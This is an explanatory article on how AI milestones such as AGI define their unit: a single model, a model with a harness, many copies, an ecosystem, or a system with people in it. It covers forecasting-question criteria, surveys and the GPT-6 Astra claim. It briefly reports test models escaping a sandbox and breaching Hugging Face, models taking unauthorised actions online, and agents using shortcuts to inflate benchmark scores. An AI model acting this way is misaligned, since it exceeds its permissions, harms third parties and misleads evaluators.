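# What counts as the AI that reaches a milestone: one model, a model with tools, many copies, or a system with people in it

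## What a milestone claim is about

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a level of achievement that someone forecasts AI will reach or announces it has reached. Examples are "AI can do any desk job as well as a trained person" and "AI has made a major scientific discovery by itself". The most famous milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, very roughly, AI as capable as people across most mental work. AGI has no universally accepted definition, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the meaning has shifted since the time when only technical papers used the term.

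People who write milestones tend to argue over what must be achieved (which jobs, how well, by when) but say only that "AI" must achieve it. That word could mean a single program, the same program with a web browser and a calculator, ten thousand copies of it, or a team of engineers who use it. The *unit* of a milestone is the entity that has to achieve it. Two people with different units in mind can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached.

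### Who relies on milestones

Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, a review of the field with predictions for the next twelve months. The last prediction in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027." In another, Benaich predicts that an "autonomous AI team" will beat human-led research on AI models "on equal time and compute" (computing power) and will set its own agenda. Unlike the AGI prediction, which gives only a date, this one specifies that the system is a team, limits its resources and rules out people setting its agenda.

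In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anybody will grade the forecast "AGI 2027" a year later. Benaich grades old forecasts strictly, requiring one with several conditions to meet all of them. Of the ten from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. But a forecast with no conditions, such as "AGI 2027", gives a grader nothing to check. Lee contrasts it with the forecasts of two groups. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and proven forecasters predicts AGI, but its definition includes a cost limit of five times what a person would cost.

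Companies that build AI use milestones both to predict progress and to set limits on their own work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and ties its decisions about development and release to them. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a section where the developer estimates when its models will reach higher tiers of risk. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on the measured strength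 of their models. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

Governments have started to rely on milestones too. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies following the European Union's Code of Practice for the most powerful models must define measurable risk tiers beforehand, in terms of what a model can do. Vagueness about what counts as the AI can then leave it unclear whether a company has to act, which is more serious than a nuisance for forecasters.

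### How a forecasting question is settled

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people put probabilities on future events, and AI is one of its main subjects. Each question has a headline, some background and a set of *resolution criteria*, the written rules that the platform's administrators later use to decide the answer. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. The background is meant to inform forecasters, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

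Metaculus administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They use Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question is not. Forecasters get no score for an Ambiguous or Annulled question. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance, one or more people who decide the answer.

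When a forecasting question doesn't specify what counts as the AI, its administrators usually annul it. Suppose a question asks whether AI will prove a certain theorem by 2030, and a mathematician proves it after six weeks of work with a chatbot. The facts are clear, but the criteria don't cover this case. The administrators must annul the question unless they can find a reading that clearly fits.

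When a question's criteria cover a case, they override its headline, sometimes with absurd results. The post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question settled as No because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Metaculus tries to keep headlines and criteria consistent. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for titles that match the conditions, and reviewers using the *Question Approval Checklist* look for headlines that are broader or narrower than the criteria.

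A forecast can change greatly depending on what counts as the AI reaching the milestone. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader discussed whether an "AI created song" would enter the charts. The reader's probability ranged from about 80% down to 5%, depending on whether a song would count if people composed it and an AI voice sang it, if AI wrote the first draft of the lyrics and people did everything else, or if a musician picked a couple of AI-made loops out of thousands.

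### The candidate units

A *model* is one trained set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without the software around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents, defines a model as "trained parameters and their architecture". This excludes the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation and any database that the model can search. Pachocki's proposal includes a milestone for a model alone, because its limits are based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

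The next candidate is a model with a *harness*. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks. A coding assistant that opens files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is a model in a harness. European law draws a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, models are components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The European Commission therefore says that an AI agent will typically count as a system.

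Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a model directs its own steps and tool use. From here on, "agent" means one running copy of a model in a harness that lets it act.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A *multi-agent system* is a group of instances, of one model or several, that work together under one operator. For example, a company might set five hundred copies to rewrite its billing software over a weekend, with one copy assigning the work. Some forecasting questions require a *unified system*, meaning one integrated enough to count as a single thing, which rules out loose collections of programs.

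An *ecosystem* consists of many interacting AI systems with different owners and no one in charge, as when the shopping agents of a million customers haggle with the sales agents of a thousand shops. The infrastructure for this exists. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to the end of August 2026, describe Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google announced in 2025. It lets agents find one another and trade tasks without seeing how the other side works. They add that the protocol does not guarantee that the other agent is any good.

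Any of these units can also include people, such as a chemist who reads each proposed experiment before a robot runs it. The *autonomy condition* is the part of a milestone that specifies what people may and may not contribute. It has to cover people the AI hires, because agents can now hire. Zhu and Cai cite a study of 303 jobs on a marketplace where software can pay people for errands, and 99 of those jobs came in through channels built for programs.

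### The notation of Zhu and Cai

Zhu and Cai argue that a reported result belongs to a whole arrangement, the *configured system*, and they write it as

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model and H is the harness. E is the environment, meaning what the system can observe, what it can do there, and what results from its actions. U is the user or institution that delegates the task, sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. This definition is wider than the "system" of Sun and colleagues, which excludes the environment. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) accept that its safety chapter concerns providers of models, not of systems. But in the same paragraph they agree to consider the system architecture, the other software that a model may be built into, and the computing power available when it runs.

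The use of the letters is that one can change them one at a time.

If only the model (**M**) changes, any difference in the result is due to the model. Published comparisons often change more than that. WebArena tests how well an AI carries out tasks on working copies of websites. In the original study, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and OpenAI later reported 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent. These figures are old, and the gain was real, but the later system had both a different model and a different way of acting (it looked at the screen and used a mouse and keyboard), so the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the model.

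The SWE-agent project gave a model its own set of commands for moving through a code repository, editing files and running tests. Performance changed although the model stayed the same. A score on a coding test therefore depends partly on the work of whoever wrote the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

**E.** An evaluator can reset a copy of a shopping site after each attempt, and mistakes there don't affect real customers. Success on the copy doesn't carry over to a live account. The environment can also differ from the one evaluators planned. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic reported that unreleased models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests, in some cases because of a misconfigured test environment.

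**U.** Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, planned and ran chemical reactions, but people had prescribed the goal and the available tools. A milestone that requires the AI to choose its own research question needs a much less specific U, such as an institution that asks only for useful chemistry. Whether a system fulfills Benaich's forecast of a research team that sets its own agenda depends on how specific U is. The human share of an achievement can also be in H, where Zhu and Cai place an operator who approves steps or takes over control on U's behalf.

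The notation has no letter for the number of instances or the budget, but Zhu and Cai ask researchers to report subagents, reasoning budget and cost. They also ask them to give a single agent the same total resources as the group it is compared with. A milestone needs the same information in a *budget clause*, the part that limits instances, computing, money or time.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, thirty attempts produce at least one success 96% of the time, with no change to M, H, E or U. Real copies are not independent. As Zhu and Cai note, they share training data, prompts and tools, and so tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the 96%. Someone or something also has to recognise a good answer among the thirty.

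### One sentence, one day, several answers

In the claim "AI has done X", X could be an audit of a small firm's yearly accounts, with every figure traced to a receipt. Everything in this table is invented and happens on the same day.

| Unit | What happened | Has "AI" done X? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | It wrote a convincing audit report without having seen a receipt | No |
| The same model in a harness that opens files and re-adds columns | One attempt, which missed an invoice entered twice | No |
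| Thirty instances of it under one operator, with a program that checks the totals and receipts | Twenty-nine attempts failed the check and one passed | Yes, at thirty times the cost |
| The agents of the firm, its bank and its suppliers, each with a different owner | They exchanged records until every figure had a receipt, though no one of them saw the whole accounts | Only if an ecosystem counts |
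| One instance in the harness and an accountant | The accountant spotted the double entry and the agent finished the job | Only if that much help is allowed |

A newspaper could correctly print "AI has audited a company's books" on Wednesday, and a forecaster who had bet against a single agent doing it by Tuesday would also be right. If the milestone has a €100 budget limit and each attempt costs €10, the operator gets ten attempts instead of thirty, and the chance of at least one success drops to about 65%.

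The verb matters too, because "has done" requires only one success, whereas "can do" suggests that the system would succeed again. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that measures how often an agent succeeds on all k repeated tries. If the tries are independent and each has probability p of success, that rate is pᵏ. On the same assumption, if the agent and the accountant together get nine audits in ten right, they have a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right.

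### The choices

Someone who writes a milestone, or has to judge whether one has arrived, must decide:

1. what the milestone is for (a warning about jobs, a trigger for a safety measure, a bet), because the purpose does most to pick the unit;
2. whether one unified system has to do all of it;
3. which tools and what harness the unit may have;
4. how many copies may work on it, and on what budget;
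5. when a group does it, what comparison would show that the group did more than one agent could have done with the same resources;
6. whether an ecosystem with no operator can reach the milestone at all;
7. what people may contribute, and how anyone would find out what they did contribute;
8. how far the public record of an actual claim answers these questions, as with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's AI, Claude, in November 2026;
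9. how to write the answers into resolution criteria before the event, while nobody yet knows whom they will favour.

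## Which unit existing definitions name, and what each choice is for

Few definitions of AGI state their unit outright, but readers can usually infer it from who or what the definition says must do the work, any words about autonomy, and any limit on cost or the number of copies.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition uses the plural "systems" and doesn't require one system to do all the work. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person at every step, but leaves room for some human help. The definition sets no limit on the number of systems or their cost, unless "outperform" includes being cheaper. A hundred thousand agents, some good at law and others at bookkeeping, would fit.

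OpenAI also made a promise that depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a rival had many specialised agents that could do most office work between them, but no single system that could, the promise would apply only if a collection counts as AGI, which the Charter leaves open. Altman (2026) didn't define AGI when he restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles* in April.

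### Eight texts compared

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". "Unaided" rules out human help, and "more cheaply" means that a thousand copies may share a task only if together they cost less than a person.

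The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do it better and more cheaply than people. This definition requires that every job have some machine that can do it (∀j ∃m), which is a weaker condition than requiring one machine that can do every job (∃m ∀j). Ten thousand programs that each do one job satisfy only the weaker condition. Forecasting questions that require a unified system use the stronger one.

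The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Both questions concern unaided machines and require them to be cheaper than people, so the unit is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect the framing, since respondents had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the second question but not before the first.

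*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in the singular, as "an AI" that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* is also about the system under test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes that framework as grading a system on separate scales for performance (from emerging to superhuman), generality and autonomy. A system therefore doesn't need a particular degree of autonomy to reach a given level of performance.

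*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines two units, a single model and many copies of it. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work by itself for days or weeks and ask for clarification when needed. The computing power used to train the model could then run millions of copies, working separately or together. Amodei calls all these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

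The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") every month. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

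The superforecasters and the AI Impacts survey both gave 2047, but for very different milestones. The survey's milestone, high-level machine intelligence, requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than people. The panel's milestone leaves out jobs that are mainly physical and allows machines to cost up to five times as much as a person. For a job that pays €60,000 a year, the machines would have to cost less than €60,000 under the survey's definition but could cost up to €300,000 under the panel's.

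The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model separately from an AI system. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how its provider sells it, and other companies can build it into their own products. A system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The separation lets lawmakers give one set of duties to the company that trains a model and another to the company that builds a recruitment tool on it, though neither definition is itself a milestone.

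| Text | Subject | Conditions on help, number or cost | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "systems" | Highly autonomous; no stated limit on number or cost | Any number of systems |
| Grace and colleagues | "machines" | Unaided; cheaper than people | Any machines, possibly a different one for each job |
| *Levels of AGI* | The system under test | Autonomy graded separately | One system |
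| Hendrycks and colleagues | "an AI" | None on autonomy; must have the full range of abilities itself | One system, without workarounds |
| Amodei | A model, then its copies | Works alone for days or weeks; millions of copies | One model for intelligence, many instances for effect |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI | Up to five times a person's cost | Whatever does the job within the cost limit |
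| AI Act, general-purpose model | A model | However its provider sells it | One model |
| AI Act, system | A machine-based system | Any of various levels of autonomy | A system as supplied or used |

### General intelligence as a property of one mind

The question of whether a machine has general intelligence is about one thing, much as a psychologist's test is about one patient. Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. They test an AI on ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% for storing new long-term memories.

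Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call "capability contortions", in which a model's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Developers put a whole archive into a model's input because it can't learn the documents permanently, and connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds create an illusion of generality, and that long inputs are not enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

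The case for one system also rests on how abilities depend on one another. In people, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. An ordinary average hides this. With ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, one can calculate a stricter family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. At p = ½ the figure drops to about 49%, and it approaches zero as p does, because of the missing memory. If an evaluator could combine GPT-5 with a separate program that stores everything, the gap in the scores would disappear, even though GPT-5 itself would still learn nothing from experience.

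Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, disagree that AGI has to be a single model. They argue that no single model leads on every benchmark, and that a system can be general by splitting a task into parts and giving each to an agent suited to it. This objection is serious because people also rely on notebooks and colleagues. But different models being best at different things shows only that a group *could* be more general than its members. The group would still have to do better than one agent with the same resources.

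A single score may describe a model with tools less well than it described earlier models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one number typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 AI models and 14 benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, one number explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the drop with models that specialise in reasoning and hand some of it to tools, but acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this.

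Even Hendrycks and colleagues don't limit "an AI" to one fixed set of weights. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights. They also tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning one, so the unit they scored included more than one model. They care whether the parts form a mind that learns and remembers.

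Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that AI can do 57% of jobs. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that makes human labour economically obsolete. That term includes physical work, which their definition of AGI doesn't.

### Jobs and economic growth

The best argument for the plural in the Charter and in the AI Impacts survey is that it makes little difference to an employer, a tax office or a worker whether one system or hundreds of programs replaced an accounts department. A definition that required a single system could lead an economist to miss a major change in the labour market because it came from many separate products.

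The economist still needs to know the cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists a definition under which AGI can automate almost all remote mental work "given adequate resources". That phrase sets no limit on cost. If replacing a translator took €2 million of computing a year, AI could meet this definition and translators would keep their jobs. The AI Impacts wording avoids this problem, but it asked respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so what is possible may still differ from what happens. For example, a hospital may keep its radiographers for years after it could replace them.

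Economic effects are also poor evidence of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They note that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mental abilities, as a dishwasher does.

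People also make the opposite mistake of waiting for AGI in the sense of one mind before they plan for job losses. A company can do without a junior analyst once several programs together do all the analyst's tasks, even if none of them could do the whole job, let alone score 100% on ten human abilities.

### Danger

If the question is whether AI could cause a disaster, the unit should include whatever can act, with any budget an attacker might have and any people who might help. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a new infectious pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They note that these types may arrive before or after AGI, so someone who waits for AGI could be too late for both.

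In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later classed its new model, Astra, as "critical" for cybersecurity (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), which in its framework means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Hugging Face's engineers had the same work to do whether or not the models that broke in were generally intelligent.

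Aguilera Briones points out that a definition can reasonably allow false alarms if it is meant to trigger protective action early, but not if it is meant to settle public disputes. A wide unit is therefore easier to justify for danger than for settling a bet. But a unit that includes people can be wide enough to count everything, since a biologist with a library card is also able to act. To avoid this, whoever writes the threshold has to compare what people can do with the AI to what the same people could do without it.

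Reaching a danger threshold doesn't show that a model has general ability. A model that can break into almost any bank may still be unable to plan a wedding. "Critical for cybersecurity" and "AGI" appeared in the news about the same model in the same week, so a reader could easily take one as proof of the other.

### Progress from one model to the next

Someone who compares models over time needs to change only the model, the M in Zhu and Cai's notation. Lassiter and Bent describe an attempt to do this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different models in one open-source harness on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. Its designers also wanted to deal with differences in cost between agents and agents that use shortcuts to raise their scores.

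A fixed harness measures only what a model can do in that harness. It may suit one company's model better than another's, and an outsider might build a better one in a month. This is acceptable for tracking progress, as long as the harness doesn't change, but not for assessing danger, because attackers will use whatever harness works best. A safety team that treats the leaderboard score as the limit of what a model can do will set its threshold too high.

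### Frameworks for judging AGI claims

In 2026 several researchers proposed ways to judge whether AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions, and that AGI is a family of related concepts with different strategic implications.

Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, sorts definitions by their "primary unit", but in a different sense from "unit" here. It means what a definition *counts*, such as tasks, jobs or a profile of mental abilities. It doesn't mean the entity that must do them. If a definition counts several things, Aguilera Briones classes it by the main one and marks it as a hybrid. The framework then rates definitions as high, partial or low on five other criteria:

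- whether competent judges could agree on a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth;
- whether it is explicit about autonomy;
- whether it specifies a standard of comparison, such as a median adult or an expert;
- whether its rules stay comparable over time.

An additional audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from it and who may change it.

The Charter's definition scores "partial" on all five. It compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify the occupations, the quality of the work, the amount of supervision, the cost or the time. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition scores "high" on testability, breadth and comparison, and "partial" on autonomy, because they don't say whether an AI that only responds to prompts would qualify.

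Aguilera Briones tries the framework on a typical claim, that current AI systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim combines an easy test (winning at many tasks) with a comparison that sounds demanding (an educated adult). It may pass if judged by tasks alone, but on the evidence from 2024 and 2025 it fails when judged by the full range of an adult's abilities, because of gaps such as memory. The economic definition can't be applied without data on jobs. The grades are one reader's opinion, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and no independent judge has yet tried the framework. The newest models may do better than those in the evidence.

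None of the five criteria specifies which entity must act. The typical claim is also unclear about this, since "systems" is plural and "adult" is singular. If one model is better than the adult at writing, another at coding and a third at chemistry, the claim can sound true even though no single model beats the adult at all three. A sixth criterion specifying the entity would remove this ambiguity.

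Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, is stricter. For Majumdar, the statement that an agent A is AGI has no meaning until the speaker specifies four things, and should be written

AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B)

where 𝒯 is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance and B is the budget. The budget covers computing, memory, the number of attempts, time and calls to outside tools. An agent's overall score is its average performance on tasks drawn according to μ, within B.

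The choice of μ can change the score a lot. Suppose a system does bookkeeping correctly 95% of the time and gives correct medical advice 40% of the time. If 90% of the tasks are bookkeeping and the rest are medical, it scores 89.5%. If the tasks are split evenly, it scores 67.5%. An economist might weight tasks by the wages people earn for them, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities equal weight.

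Majumdar's notation doesn't fix the unit either. In it, A is any rule that takes what has happened so far and produces a next action, so A can be a single model or a thousand copies with a coordinator. The budget partly determines which of these can reach the milestone. One copy running for a thousand hours uses about as much computing as a thousand copies running for one hour, but only the group can meet a one-hour deadline. A writer who limits time but not computing therefore favours large groups, perhaps without meaning to.

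Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. A judge can still test one particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate how well it would do on the rest.

### The GPT-6 Astra claim

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents the announcement alongside the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI.

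Brockman refers to one model, while the Charter refers to "systems". The demonstrations used a third unit, a model in a harness that operated other software. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI also reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These results are impressive, but they don't establish whether Astra meets any of the definitions in the table. The Charter's definition would require evidence about most economically valuable work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone would require a comparison with top professionals in each occupation, including costs. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would require testing all ten abilities, including long-term memory.

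Brockman didn't present the claim as something to be evaluated. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack, a technology publication, that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

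## Requiring one unified system

The OpenAI Charter leaves open whether several AI systems together can count as AGI. A few forecasting questions settle this with a *unity clause*, which requires one unified system to do every task on a list.

The best-known unity clause is in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). To count as "weakly general", an AI must be "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

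- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
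- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus counts a system as unified if its parts are well enough integrated. The stated purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". Metaculus gives two examples of integration, joined by "or". The system can explain how it worked out an SAT answer or a Winograd schema, or it can describe its progress and name the objects it sees while it plays the game. A system that can explain its maths may therefore not have to talk about its game, and because these are only examples, a judge could also accept some other sign of integration.

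The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies. If people disagree about a particular system, the question's author votes along with two AI experts of the author's choosing. The question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), closes on January 1, 2200, and the author is unlikely to be available for a vote that late.

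Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has harder tasks. A copy under the same title on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try hard to identify it as an AI. With suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must also do well on multiple-choice questions from many fields and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. The unity clause is the same, except that the system reports on its model-building instead of its game. The author and two chosen experts can also settle this question by vote, without a demonstration or a developer's statement.

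Metaculus has since loosened the multiple-choice condition. The version on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded on March 15, 2026 requires only the 90% average. The test has 57 subjects, so a system could score 100% in 52 of them and 0% in the other five and still average 91%.

### The current forecasts

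Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one estimate for each question. The first row below comes from Anthony's question page at the end of October 2025, the second from Longterm Wiki, the third from an undated Metaculus list made after mid-May 2026, and the last from the general-AI question on Metaculus.

| When Metaculus showed the estimate | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
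| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | no figure | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| After November 10, 2026 | no figure | April 15, 2030 |

In about a year, the estimate for general AI moved more than three years closer, while the estimate for weakly general AI moved by about six weeks. Both estimates are still uncertain. In the undated list, the middle half of the probability fell between September 2026 and November 2029 for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI.

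### The clause in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, one question was about the "first unified AI system" to meet four criteria. Three of the criteria, an adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields and programming problems, resemble tasks in the Metaculus question on general AI. The fourth, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, is from the Metaculus question on weakly general AI.

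The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. Forecasters made their last updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On October 31, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, even though that question also requires building the model car. The dates probably differ more because of who was forecasting than because of how the questions were worded.

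A follow-up survey suggests that requiring one unified system doesn't make a milestone hard to reach if the tasks aren't hard. Hadshar reports that the survey defined AGI by its economic effect, as "cheap AI systems" (plural) that can fully substitute for human labour. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, whereas their median date for the unified system was 2060. The groups differ, since only 32 to 34 superforecasters answered the question about the unified system and 78 answered the survey. Still, most of them evidently thought one system could pass four tests long before any number of systems could replace workers.

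### Why forecasters want the clause

Without a unity clause, a company could meet the four criteria for weakly general AI with four separate programs: a chatbot for the Turing test, a language model tuned on Winograd schemas, a maths solver that reads images and a program trained to play one game. A short script could send each task to the right program, but the bundle might be useless for a fifth task, such as planning a train journey.

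The four tasks are meant as a sample of what a general system can do, and a sample is informative only if nobody has built the system around it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one in ten systems entered for the test is general, that a general system passes 90% of the time, and that a system that isn't general passes with probability q. The chance that a system that passed is general is then

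0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q)

If the clause keeps out bundles and q is 5%, the chance is 67%. If companies may enter bundles, they can build a good program for each task, and q might rise to 90%. The chance then falls to 10%, the same as before the test, so passing provides no information.

### What forecasters dispute

A company could also build for the test by training an existing language model further on SAT maths, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model could then do all these tasks with one set of weights and talk about each of them. Critics of the Metaculus questions argue that this would satisfy the unity clause even though the model might be no better at anything else. Defenders reply that the four tasks are so different because a single system that can do all of them without special training would have to be fairly general.

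The defenders are probably right about the intention, but the text supports the critics. Apart from the 100-hour limit on play, the weakly general question restricts special preparation only by limiting SAT exams in the training data, and it allows other maths problems. The critics also point out that Metaculus doesn't intend the clause as a test of introspection. An explanation may therefore count even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer.

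Bettors have disagreed about the clause too. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened when Metaculus's estimated arrival date for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025, and at one point before the deadline the market stood at 29%. One user bet 500 mana, the site's play currency, on No "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". Another thought AI had met every condition except the Turing test and unification, and called unification "somewhat subjective". A third replied that no AI had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree.

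The user who bet 500 mana was taking a risk, because the market's creator planned to settle it as Yes if AI seemed to qualify and most industry experts agreed, rather than apply the Metaculus criteria strictly. The creator had bet on No as well, expecting weak AGI to arrive but doubting that the experts would recognise it. Another user objected that relying on industry experts was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. That objection applies at least as much to Metaculus, where a developer's own statement can settle the question.

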